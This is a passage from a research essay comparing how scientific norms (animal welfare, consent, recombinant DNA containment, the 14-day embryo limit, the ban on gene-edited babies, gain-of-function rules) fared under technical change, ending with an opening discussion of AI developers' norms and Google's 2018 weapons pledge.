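| November 2018 | Second summit | Too risky at this time | Agreed standards, forming a "pathway" towards trials |
| September 2020 | International commission | Not yet | Reliable edits without unwanted changes, and a national decision after public dialogue |
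| March 2023 | Third summit | Unacceptable at this time | Evidence of safety, public debate and rules for governing its use |

None of these statements was as absolute as Article 13, and even the NIH committee had included the words "at present". The biggest change came in 2017, when the National Academies turned reasons for waiting into criteria for going ahead. They also replaced the first summit's demand for broad social consensus with continuing public participation, which is much easier to achieve.

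Some of this change did not weaken the norm, because scientists who object to editing as unsafe should change their minds if there is better evidence of safety. But dropping the condition of social consensus did weaken it, because no laboratory result could show that consensus had become unnecessary. The third summit partly reversed the trend. Its organisers did not repeat the call for a pathway to trials and, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, said that both the safety evidence and the public debate were incomplete.

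### He Jiankui's experiment

On 26 November 2018, the day before the second summit opened, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born to another couple the following year.

He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a working copy and resist infection. But the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation, and one twin appeared to have kept a normal copy of the gene. The children did not need editing to avoid catching HIV from their fathers, because clinics can wash sperm to remove the virus. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof the experiment gave any protection.

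Chinese health ministry rules had prohibited using genetically altered embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval and had other men take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and so could not legally have IVF. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. His ethics application cited the National Academies' 2017 report as support, although the experiment failed the report's criteria because there was a reasonable alternative.

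Several American scientists knew some of this beforehand. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, says he called the plan reckless when He Jiankui told him about it in February 2018. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. According to the Associated Press, Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he remained an adviser. No scientist is known to have warned the Chinese authorities. Those who objected shared the norm against making edited babies, but did not seem to think it obliged them to report someone about to break it.

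Public condemnation was almost immediate. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called it a failure of self-regulation. The Harvard geneticist George Church was one of the few prominent scientists to urge a more balanced response. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave his two colleagues lighter sentences.

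### Whether the norm failed or held

The norm did not protect the three children. Scientists had relied on colleagues to respect it, so a determined man with forged papers and access to a fertility clinic could ignore it.

The norm still survived by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, because nearly everyone agreed that it had been broken. He Jiankui himself claimed to be acting ethically and published a set of principles for embryo editing. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, was the next person to announce similar plans, saying in 2019 that he wanted to help deaf couples have hearing children. Rebrikov promised to seek official approval, but the Russian health ministry said such work was premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

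*Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, describes He's experiment as the only publicly known case of births from edited embryos. Other cases could have gone unnoticed, because an edited pregnancy looks like any other IVF pregnancy. The world learned about the twins because He wanted credit for them, but a clinic with paying customers and no scientific ambitions could keep quiet. Most IVF clinics that have not edited an embryo are also not evidence of restraint, since very few ever wanted to.

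The breach led governments to strengthen the rule. China amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited embryos, and BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* interprets the amendment as a response to He. Japan's guidelines already banned implanting them but set no penalty, according to Science Japan. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that the Japanese parliament made it a crime in July 2026, with a sentence of up to ten years. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days.

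South Africa's position is less settled. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing.

### The companies and the ten-year moratorium

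In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The Alliance is the trade association that Lanphier had chaired in 2015. The three organisations argued that heritable editing was unsafe and that most couples had better alternatives.

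The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium were giving up their own experiments. These organisations' members mostly work on somatic therapies, so they give up little by supporting a moratorium, and it protects them from a scandal that might frighten patients and investors. Their arguments may still be right, but their support is weak evidence that researchers would follow the norm when tempted to break it.

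The companies under most suspicion had not signed.

| Company | Stated aim | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Prevent inherited disease and enhance traits, including intelligence | Its co-founder discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras |
| Manhattan Genomics | Prevent inherited disease | Closed in March 2026 |
| Preventive | Find out whether editing can safely prevent serious disease | Reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates |

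Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio was raising money in June 2025. When Palmgren (2025) described the other two start-ups that November in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, neither had disclosed which diseases it would target.

In response, the three organisations asked regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* also says nobody should proceed without safety data from several generations of primates. Refusing recognition could deter an academic who needs publications and grants, but it would matter less to a company that has private investors and can keep its methods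 secret.

As far as outsiders can tell, this pressure did not cause Manhattan Genomics to close. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" and immediately started a new company, Origin Genomics. The new company said it was "solely focused on research" and would work only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight. The statement may be sincere, but it commits the company to little, since American rules already prevent it from using edited embryos for anything but research.

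### Base editing and the problem of mosaic embryos

Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA. Early embryos are bad at repairing such cuts and can lose large pieces of a chromosome or a whole one. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA and cuts at most one strand. On 1 June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* that they had tried base editing on human embryos they did not intend to implant.

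The team, led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University, targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes involved in making haemoglobin. They found no large deletions at the edited sites, and the targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 samples they checked. When they injected the editor into fertilised eggs as a protein, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages the team was looking for, compared with none of 19 when they injected RNA instructions for making the editor.

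But seven of the nine embryos that they could check cell by cell were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. This makes it hard to test an embryo before implanting it, because testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells and ten lack the edit. If a clinic removes five cells at random, there is a 58% chance that all five will look correct. In practice clinics take cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, so the test may be even less informative about the future child.

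Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes the gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor as saying "the cat's out of the bag". The version of the study that *Nature* published in September was less encouraging, because the team now reported some large deletions, though far fewer than with ordinary CRISPR, and unpredictable changes elsewhere in the genome. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) quotes Egli as saying that nobody could currently use the method safely to produce healthy children.

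Egli's experiment did not break the norm, since nobody became pregnant. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) supports at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use but opposes banning this kind of laboratory work. The distinction between laboratory research and heritable use is clear in principle, but experiments that explain early development also bring clinical use closer.

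### The case for edited babies

The medical argument for editing embryos begins with couples who cannot have an unaffected child by choosing among their embryos. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, for example, every embryo will inherit it. If each parent instead carries only one faulty copy of the gene, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease, so a clinic can usually find a healthy one.

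Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The international commission thought there might be up to 200 such couples in India with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease. The number could grow, because somatic gene therapy helps people with these diseases live long enough to have children but does not change the genes they pass on.

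Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples. If editing proved safe, she would consider offering it to women who produce few embryos. If two carriers of cystic fibrosis have five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about one in a thousand, but with two embryos it is one in 16. One obstacle is that clinics would have to edit embryos before they could tell which were affected, which would expose healthy embryos to the risks of editing.

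Another argument for embryo editing is its cost. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's co-founder, once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while somatic gene therapies often cost millions per patient. In a statement quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Harrington said that embryo editing could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proves safe.

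Donrich Thaldar, a South African law professor, argues that his country's constitutional protection of reproductive autonomy should cover heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan dispute the claim that edits are permanent, arguing that new ways of reversing them weaken the case for prohibition. Reversal might spare later generations, but it could not undo harm that an edit had already done to a child's development.

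Critics reply that "preventing disease" misdescribes the choice. In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out that an embryo before implantation is only a possible person, and that the parents could adopt, use a donor or decide not to have a child. On this view, editing satisfies the parents' wish for a healthy child genetically related to both of them, rather than rescuing a patient. The wish is reasonable, but it is a weaker justification for exposing that child and its descendants to unknown risks.

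They also doubt that companies could make much money from so few patients without moving on to enhancement. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, agrees about the market. He told a private conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that heritable modification had no real medical benefit and was useful only for enhancement. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, fears that parents would then feel obliged to edit their children's genes. A parent who had suffered racial discrimination, for instance, might reluctantly choose lighter skin for a child.

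Enhancement would be hard to achieve because many genes and the environment affect traits such as intelligence, and nobody knows which combinations of genes to change. However, a company could sell it before it worked.

### Why there has been no known repetition

Law is probably the most important restraint in the United States. For about a decade, Congress's annual spending bills have included a rider that stops the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos. Such trials need the FDA's permission, so the rider makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But it does not apply in Próspera or the Emirates, so it cannot explain why nobody is known to have started such a pregnancy abroad.

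Technical risk can explain more of that. A clinic that produced a sick child could face lawsuits and lose its other customers, even in a country without a specific ban. Berry claimed that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations that called for the moratorium thought that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Both could be right, because a team could implant edited embryos long before anyone knew whether it was safe.

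Ordinary fertility clinics lack interest because demand is weak. They can already help most of their patients by testing embryos. Lack of money mattered until recently, but it is becoming a worse explanation. Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong has invested in Preventive, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that the company had raised about $30 million.

Professional disapproval is harder to separate from the other causes, because scientists disapprove partly on grounds of safety. KQED quotes the gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov calling the practice "absolutely beyond the pale ethically and clinically". The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. No law required this restriction, and the institute gave up possible income by imposing it, so it is better evidence of a working norm than a statement signed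 by people who never wanted to edit embryos.

Disapproval also seems to be weakening. A co-inventor of one of the newer editing methods advises Preventive, and Manhattan Genomics recruited established fertility specialists. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* quotes the prominent embryologist Shoukhrat Mitalipov as strongly supporting the company's mission. In 2018, such ties could have ruined a scientist's reputation. These scientists say they want to wait until editing is safe, so they still observe the current norm, but they are preparing for when its conditions are met.

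Public opinion may not stop people from making gene-edited babies. In a 2020 Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before anyone tries the technique in patients, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). No such rules exist, and the American restriction has to be renewed every year. The House's spending bill for 2027 includes it again (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). A temporary measure is funding the government until the end of 2026 (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government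 through December*, 2026). Such measures normally carry over the previous year's restrictions, so Congress will soon have to decide whether to keep this one. If it lapsed, companies could ask the FDA to allow a trial, and the FDA would have to judge whether the evidence of safety was good enough.

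## What the surviving and the eroded norms have in common

Each of the six norms remains in at least one official text, so all six survived in wording. The results for coverage and observance are much more mixed. The table shows how each norm scored after the technical changes that tested it.

| Norm | Technical change | Wording | Coverage | Observance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least pain for laboratory animals | Anaesthetics; genetically altered mice | Stricter | Wider | Probably good on paperwork; unclear on pain and numbers |
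| Consent to medical experiments, to 1979 | Blind trials; penicillin | Survived | Patchy; wide for US federally funded research from 1974 | Poor before 1974; probably better afterwards |
| Consent in data and online research | Large databases; online platforms; language models | Survived | Narrower | Unclear |
| Containment of recombinant DNA | Cheap, widespread gene cloning | Survived, with heavy revision | About a fifth of NIH-funded studies from 1981 | Mostly good, with known breaches |
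| 14-day limit on embryos | Longer embryo culture from 2016 | Survived in British law; gone from the main international guidelines | All embryos in Britain; no embryo models | No known breach |
| No gene-edited babies | CRISPR, from 2012 | Survived, with conditions for lifting it | Wider, with gaps | One known breach, three children |

### The doubtful entries

Animal researchers report the severity of their own procedures, and the yearly totals cannot show how many animals they use to answer a given question. The judgement "probably good" therefore applies only to licences and certificates.

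Consent to medical experiments is the hardest row to score, because its worst failures, including the Nazi experiments, had little to do with technology. Only blind trials and penicillin really tested the consent norm against technical change, and researchers handled both badly. The improvement after 1974 is an inference from the new system of prior approval, since nobody has measured researchers' conduct the same way before and after.

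For data research, "narrower" is also an inference, because there is no count of the studies that fall outside the Common Rule. The inference rests on two facts. Research on large databases grew while the government widened the exemptions, and the rule never applied to companies experimenting on their own users. It is unclear how well the norm is observed, because secret experiments usually become known only if somebody publishes them.

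The recombinant DNA score covers NIH's detailed containment rules, not the broader principle that precautions should match the risk, because one can check who had to follow the rules.

The 14-day limit remains in British law, but the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped it in 2021, so judging by British law alone would overstate how well the limit has survived. The record on gene-edited babies includes only births that outsiders know about.

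### Gates, definitions and numbers

A gate is a requirement researchers must meet before they can start work, such as getting a licence or a grant. Gates have the best record of any predictor of whether a norm survives. Doctors wrote consent codes for decades with little visible effect on research, until Congress made a review board's approval a condition of federal money. In Britain, licences brought every animal experimenter and embryo researcher under one set of rules. But biologists observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA without any gate. A gate also doesn't help if the people in charge of it are breaking the norm themselves, as the US Public Health Service did at Tuskegee. And it doesn't apply to researchers who don't need the licence or the money, which is why Facebook could experiment on its users without a review board's approval.

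Private organizations can also act as gatekeepers. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes how testing by Underwriters Laboratories, an independent American service, was voluntary, but companies that went without it regularly lost market share. None of the six norms has been backed by commercial pressure that strong. The closest example is the Broad Institute's refusal to let its licensees use its gene-editing methods for heritable changes.

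A rule defined by harm tends to keep applying as technology changes better than one defined by technique. British law covers procedures that may hurt a protected animal at least as much as a needle would, so it applied to genetically altered mice when laboratories began to breed them. The recombinant DNA guidelines covered fragments of natural DNA, and Genentech could avoid them by building a gene from chemicals. However, somebody has to judge the harm, and a harm-based rule works best if that person does not want to run the experiment. Review boards can waive consent for studies that pose "minimal risk", and the Zurich researchers insisted that their secret experiment on Reddit qualified as low-risk.

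Countable limits make breaches obvious, which should help people observe them. The British 14-day limit has survived ten years of real pressure, but it is the only good example, and the international guidelines contained the same number. A numerical limit also doesn't help cover a new technique that has no agreed point to start counting from, as with embryo models. Sometimes people meet the number and forget its purpose. For example, many assume that a medical record is anonymous once HIPAA's 18 identifiers are removed, even though what remains may still identify the patient.

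### Breaches, costs and outsiders

Visible breaches have often led to stricter rules. Tuskegee led to the National Research Act, and He Jiankui's experiment led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Lesch (2023) uses the international ban on torture to argue that institutions' responses to violations can develop a norm. But Neisser's injections led to a Prussian directive that did little to restrain doctors, and the Facebook experiment did not bring companies under the Common Rule. Exposure seems to help most when it leads someone to set up a check that research must pass.

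How much a norm hinders research is a better predictor of whether researchers follow it. Physiologists could use anaesthetics and still get their results, whereas the Tuskegee researchers could not have continued their study if they had given the men penicillin. Asking a million people for consent to use their records is expensive, and researchers have mostly obtained exemptions or waivers. The 1974 pause is the clearest exception, because biologists in a competitive field gave up experiments they wanted to do, although they expected the pause to be short. The 14-day limit began to hinder research only in 2016, and British researchers have obeyed it since, but they are legally required to.

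An outside constituency is a group that cares about the norm and does not depend on the profession. Antivivisectionists kept animal experiments in front of Parliament for years, and Cambridge's citizens obtained laboratory inspections that NIH had not required. People whose records are in research databases are much harder to organise, because most do not know their records are there. But outsiders who win a law may not control how officials apply it. Within seven years of the *Cruelty to Animals Act*, a scientists' association was advising the Home Secretary on who should get a licence.

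### Scheduled revision and evidence of danger

Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend recurring reviews so that oversight keeps up with a technology and how people use it. This is sensible, but the six cases offer little evidence that scheduling reviews is enough. The Common Rule has the clearest schedule, yet federal agencies do not appear to have completed either of the re-examinations of "identifiable" that were due by 2023. NIH initially had no procedure for changing its recombinant DNA guidelines. After adopting one, it revised the guidelines repeatedly because scientists complained and wanted changes. Nobody with comparable influence was pressing for a stricter definition of "identifiable".

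Evidence about danger affected the rules on recombinant DNA, which NIH relaxed most for the bacterium that scientists knew best. It also helps explain why most people who favour gene-edited babies say they want to wait. Researchers have also shown that they can identify people from supposedly anonymous data, but this did not lead the government to require consent for more studies. The 14-day limit on growing embryos survived without any evidence of danger, because the objection to growing them for longer was never mainly about safety. It may matter who would be harmed, since a leak from a recombinant DNA laboratory could have infected the scientists themselves, while a leak of medical records mostly harms strangers.

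As a rough pattern, norms continued to cover new techniques when researchers had to pass a mandatory check and the rule's definition included the technique. Without such a check, researchers still observed a norm if there were few of them, they believed the danger was real, and they expected the sacrifice to be small or temporary. Breaches and outside pressure mattered mostly because they led to mandatory checks.

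### What research on international norms adds

Political scientists have studied similar questions about norms between states. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise an influential model by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which campaigners persuade governments one by one to adopt a norm. Once about a third of states have adopted it, including those whose support is critical, the norm spreads much more easily. Eventually governments follow it as a matter of course.

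The model helps to explain why a profession can struggle to maintain its norms when a cheap technique brings in newcomers. Suppose 60 of the 150 laboratories in a field, or 40%, follow a norm. If 100 new laboratories arrive unaware of it, the share falls to 24%, even though no laboratory has abandoned the norm. The one-third threshold comes from research on states, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same figure for laboratories. But the number of states rarely grows this much, so a norm's early success can be less permanent in a profession than a theory based on states would suggest.

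In a 2012 article that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann discuss, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that a norm starts to erode when people break it and nobody punishes them. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they use six cases to examine what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. People abolish a precise norm when conditions are changing, because they cannot reinterpret it to fit, but they narrow the scope of a vague norm when conditions are stable.

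This is a serious warning about numerical limits. The international stem cell guidelines fit the prediction, because the society that issues them deleted the number after embryo culture improved. Britain has kept the limit, perhaps because those who want to change it don't yet have enough support to get a bill through Parliament. Consent in data research fits only partly. Officials narrowed a vague norm, as the theory suggests, but did so while technology was changing quickly.

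Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that scholars declare norms dead too often. They re-examine four supposedly dead norms, including those against torture and the use of mercenaries, and argue that states modified or replaced them, or that they became obsolete. They also consider compliance a poor measure of a norm's strength. The history of animal experiments supports their view, since the Three Rs replaced Hall's principles but kept most of their content. But if any modified version of a norm counts as survival, it is very hard for a norm to fail. And a consent principle that survives elsewhere does not protect a patient whose records no longer fall under a consent rule.

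Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes about a norm's validity, meaning whether anyone should follow it at all, are more dangerous to it than disputes about its application. Application disputes are normal because drafters cannot foresee every situation, and settling them can make a norm stronger.

Their example of a norm in trouble is itself a moratorium, the pause on commercial whaling that the International Whaling Commission voted for in 1982. By the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. Later the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was right. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a book comparing whaling with five other cases, supports the general claim but adds that disputes over how to apply a norm are safe only if they do not become permanent. In its four modern cases, disputes moved on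 to whether the norm itself was valid because of how fair people thought the international institutions were.

The distinction between disputing whether a rule is binding and disputing how it applies fits some of the six histories well. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell challenged the binding force of the recombinant DNA guidelines, and NIH's committee rejected a voluntary code. Arguments over whether curare counted as an anaesthetic were about how to apply the animal rules, and settling them made the rules stronger.

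Consent in data research is an awkward case for the theory. Hardly anyone disputed that researchers should get consent from human subjects, but officials and researchers argued about who counted as a subject. This was a question of application, and the answers left much research outside the rule. A norm can lose much of its coverage this way while everyone involved still endorses it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test would give little warning of this loss, because a study outside the rule does not breach it.

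### A first test: secrecy about nuclear fission

In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to stop physicists publishing on fission and failed, but a similar plan succeeded in 1940. The two attempts test the pattern, because if it is right, the conditions should have changed between them.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* that the plan nearly worked. By early April, American groups had agreed to delay their papers, two leading British physicists supported the scheme, and the editor of the *Physical Review* knew about it.

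Joliot's team refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They feared that rivals would publish first and that they could then lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. And they took an inaccurate American news release as a sign that the secret was already out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's explanation seems more reliable because he quotes the telegrams. *Nature* published the team's next results on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments to the possibilities of uranium.

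Szilard's idea also conflicted with an older norm. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought publishing results was basic to scientific morality. His first response was "Nuts!", though he later agreed to go along with the majority. New rules about a dangerous technology may have to compete with professional norms that people already sincerely hold.

In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send it papers they were unsure about publishing, and Breit's subcommittee on uranium advised them which to hold back. Breit told the editors he expected the papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so physicists would not lose credit. By then Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, told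 Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

The conditions had changed as the pattern requires. Editors could hold papers back, authors had less to lose, and the danger seemed much more real. Within a few weeks Breit had stopped American publication of sensitive fission research. Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and praises the scientists' complete cooperation. The government had declined to take charge, and an admiral had suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

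But since the danger, the cost and the gate all changed within about a year, we cannot tell from this episode which mattered most. Secrecy also had an unintended effect. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that Soviet physicists noticed the drop in American papers, took it to confirm their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously. The voluntary system also did not have to last long, because most American physicists soon joined the war effort and the Manhattan Project then imposed military secrecy.

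### A second test: research that makes viruses more dangerous

The other test is the long argument over "gain-of-function" research on viruses. Researchers began with a voluntary pause, and the US government then took over.

| Date | Decision | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers announce a 60-day pause on some bird flu experiments, which lasts about a year | Those who agreed to it |
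| October 2014 | The US government pauses funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Researchers with federal funding |
| December 2017 | The government lifts the pause and requires extra review instead | Researchers with federal health funding |
| May 2024 | The government announces a broader oversight policy, due to start a year later | Institutions with federal funding |
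| May 2025 | A presidential order suspends research in a newly defined "dangerous" category | Researchers with federal funding |
| July 2026 | A new policy prohibits federal funding for that category | Institutions with federal funding |

The 2012 pause looks much like the one in 1974. In each case, a small group stopped work for a limited period while others discussed the rules, and no signatory is known to have broken the agreement. This fits the pattern for a norm without a gate, but it does not show that such a pause could have lasted ten years.

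The pattern also correctly predicts that coverage ends where federal funding does. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the government wants to manage the risks of privately funded research too, but would need Congress to pass a law. For now, an institution that breaks the new policy can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties are a strong threat to universities but do little to deter companies with their own investors.

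Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens. Officials will now consider the possible consequences of research on any biological agent. This should help the policy cover new techniques, but judging possible harm is harder than checking a list. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's own summary, published by ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules less clear. Huxiu notes that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

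The pattern did not predict how unstable the rules would be. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a January 2025 memorandum that told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. According to Reason (2025), the new administration suspended the 2024 policy before it started. The final replacement appeared almost 15 months after the presidential order. Agencies then had 90 days to set up an independent review board and 120 days to publish guidance. By early December 2026, it was unclear whether they had done either. A government can enforce a norm more widely than a profession can, but each new administration can change the terms.

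Even this policy relies on researchers' honesty. Cobb notes that scientists and their institutions must make the initial judgement about whether a project might be dangerous, and sign a statement if they think it is not. The review board can assess only the projects that reach it. A scientist not personally committed to the norm has a reason to interpret "dangerous" narrowly.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

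Six cases are too few to separate the effects of eight predictors. Even if each predictor were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The predictors also tend to occur together. The British law of 1876 introduced licences, inspectors and penalties after a visible scandal and a campaign by outsiders, so nobody can tell how well the licences would have worked without the rest.

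Most of the evidence is British or American. The German material comes largely from a period when the state came to promote abuse, and the Chinese material concerns one extraordinary breach. Countries with weaker regulators, or with professions that do not publish their disputes, might show a different pattern. The two test cases are also mainly American, and their outcomes were known before anyone applied the pattern to them. They are useful for checking the pattern for obvious contradictions, but they do not test whether it can predict outcomes.

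Scoring also requires judgement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that scholars who use different concepts of strength often reach competing conclusions about norms. For example, Panke and Petersohn think the norm against using mercenaries died, while Percy and Sandholtz think it changed. The table has the same problem. Scoring recombinant DNA by its general principle instead of its detailed rules would move it from the norms that lost coverage to those that kept it, and the case for defining rules by harm would lose one of its main examples.

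### Whether law and funders did all the work

A sceptic could accept nearly every score in the table and still reject the hope that professional norms survive the loss of control. The sceptic would argue that in the successful cases control only passed from the profession to Parliament, Congress, NIH or a licensing authority, and that the norm lasted because whoever took over enforced it. Where nobody took over, as with Facebook's experiment or the private use of anonymous records, the norm had little effect. The argument has a practical basis in Vermeer's finding that effective governance has usually focused on physical assets that somebody can monitor and control, and that information is much harder to govern.

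Backing from a law or a funder explains coverage very well. None of the six norms clearly kept wide coverage after a technique spread unless a law or a funder extended the norm to newcomers. The examples of restraint without such backing mostly involve small groups, short periods or people who wanted to publish. The companies that voluntarily followed NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines knew that Congress might regulate them if they did not.

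The sceptic's reading is less convincing on observance. Breit's censorship committee had no legal power over authors or editors. The Rockefeller team destroyed its embryos to comply with guidelines, and many biosafety committees reviewed more research than NIH required. *Mercenaries* (Percy, 2007) finds a strong norm alongside notoriously weak international law, so a norm can be strong without strong law behind it. These examples show that people sometimes follow a norm when no law or funder makes them, but not how long they would keep following it if breaking it brought a large reward.

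Lawmakers and funders also drew on norms that scientists had already written down. Much of the 1876 Act came from rules scientists had proposed five years earlier, and NIH's first guidelines relied heavily on the agreement at Asilomar. If the professions had written nothing, legislators might have acted later or produced much cruder rules. This suggests that professional norms often determined what later rules required, and that laws and funders determined how many people had to follow them.

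## What the record implies for AI developers

AI developers have written many norms, but most bind only the company that wrote them. The six older norms kept wide coverage only where a law or a funder extended them to newcomers. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and the leading firms get most of their money from investors and customers rather than from a research agency that could attach conditions.

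### Which norms exist and whom they bind

The political philosopher Rob Reich called AI's professional ethics "immature" in a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), citing mainly the lack of sanctions. Other scientists shunned He Jiankui for editing babies' genes, but Reich thought almost nobody could name an AI scientist who had been shunned over a model. He expected no professional consequences, for example, for a developer who trained a model to predict from people's faces whether they will commit crimes. Medical researchers need a review board's approval and drug makers need permission for trials, but an AI developer could train a model and release it to anyone.

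Reich's comparison makes biology look a little better than it was, since several scientists knew of He's plans and none is known to have reported him. It is also dated, because some American states now regulate the largest developers. But his objection to company codes still holds, because society is no better off if one company refuses to do something harmful and another does it.

| Norm | Where developers wrote it down | Whom it binds |
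|---|---|---|
| Professional conduct | Code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Members, who join by choice |
| Limits on military use | Company principles, usage policies and contracts | The company, and customers who accept its terms |
| Restraint in publishing | Mostly custom and case-by-case decisions | Whoever chooses to follow it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Safety frameworks | The company, with some legal backing in California and New York |
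| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Safety frameworks | The company |

The field has also tried to write norms for everyone at once. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held a meeting at Asilomar and published 23 principles, which many prominent researchers and executives signed. Under one principle, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it doesn't specify which teams must do what. By Finnemore's distinction this is a principle and not yet a norm, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken it.

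### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and, AP reported, published its AI principles days later.

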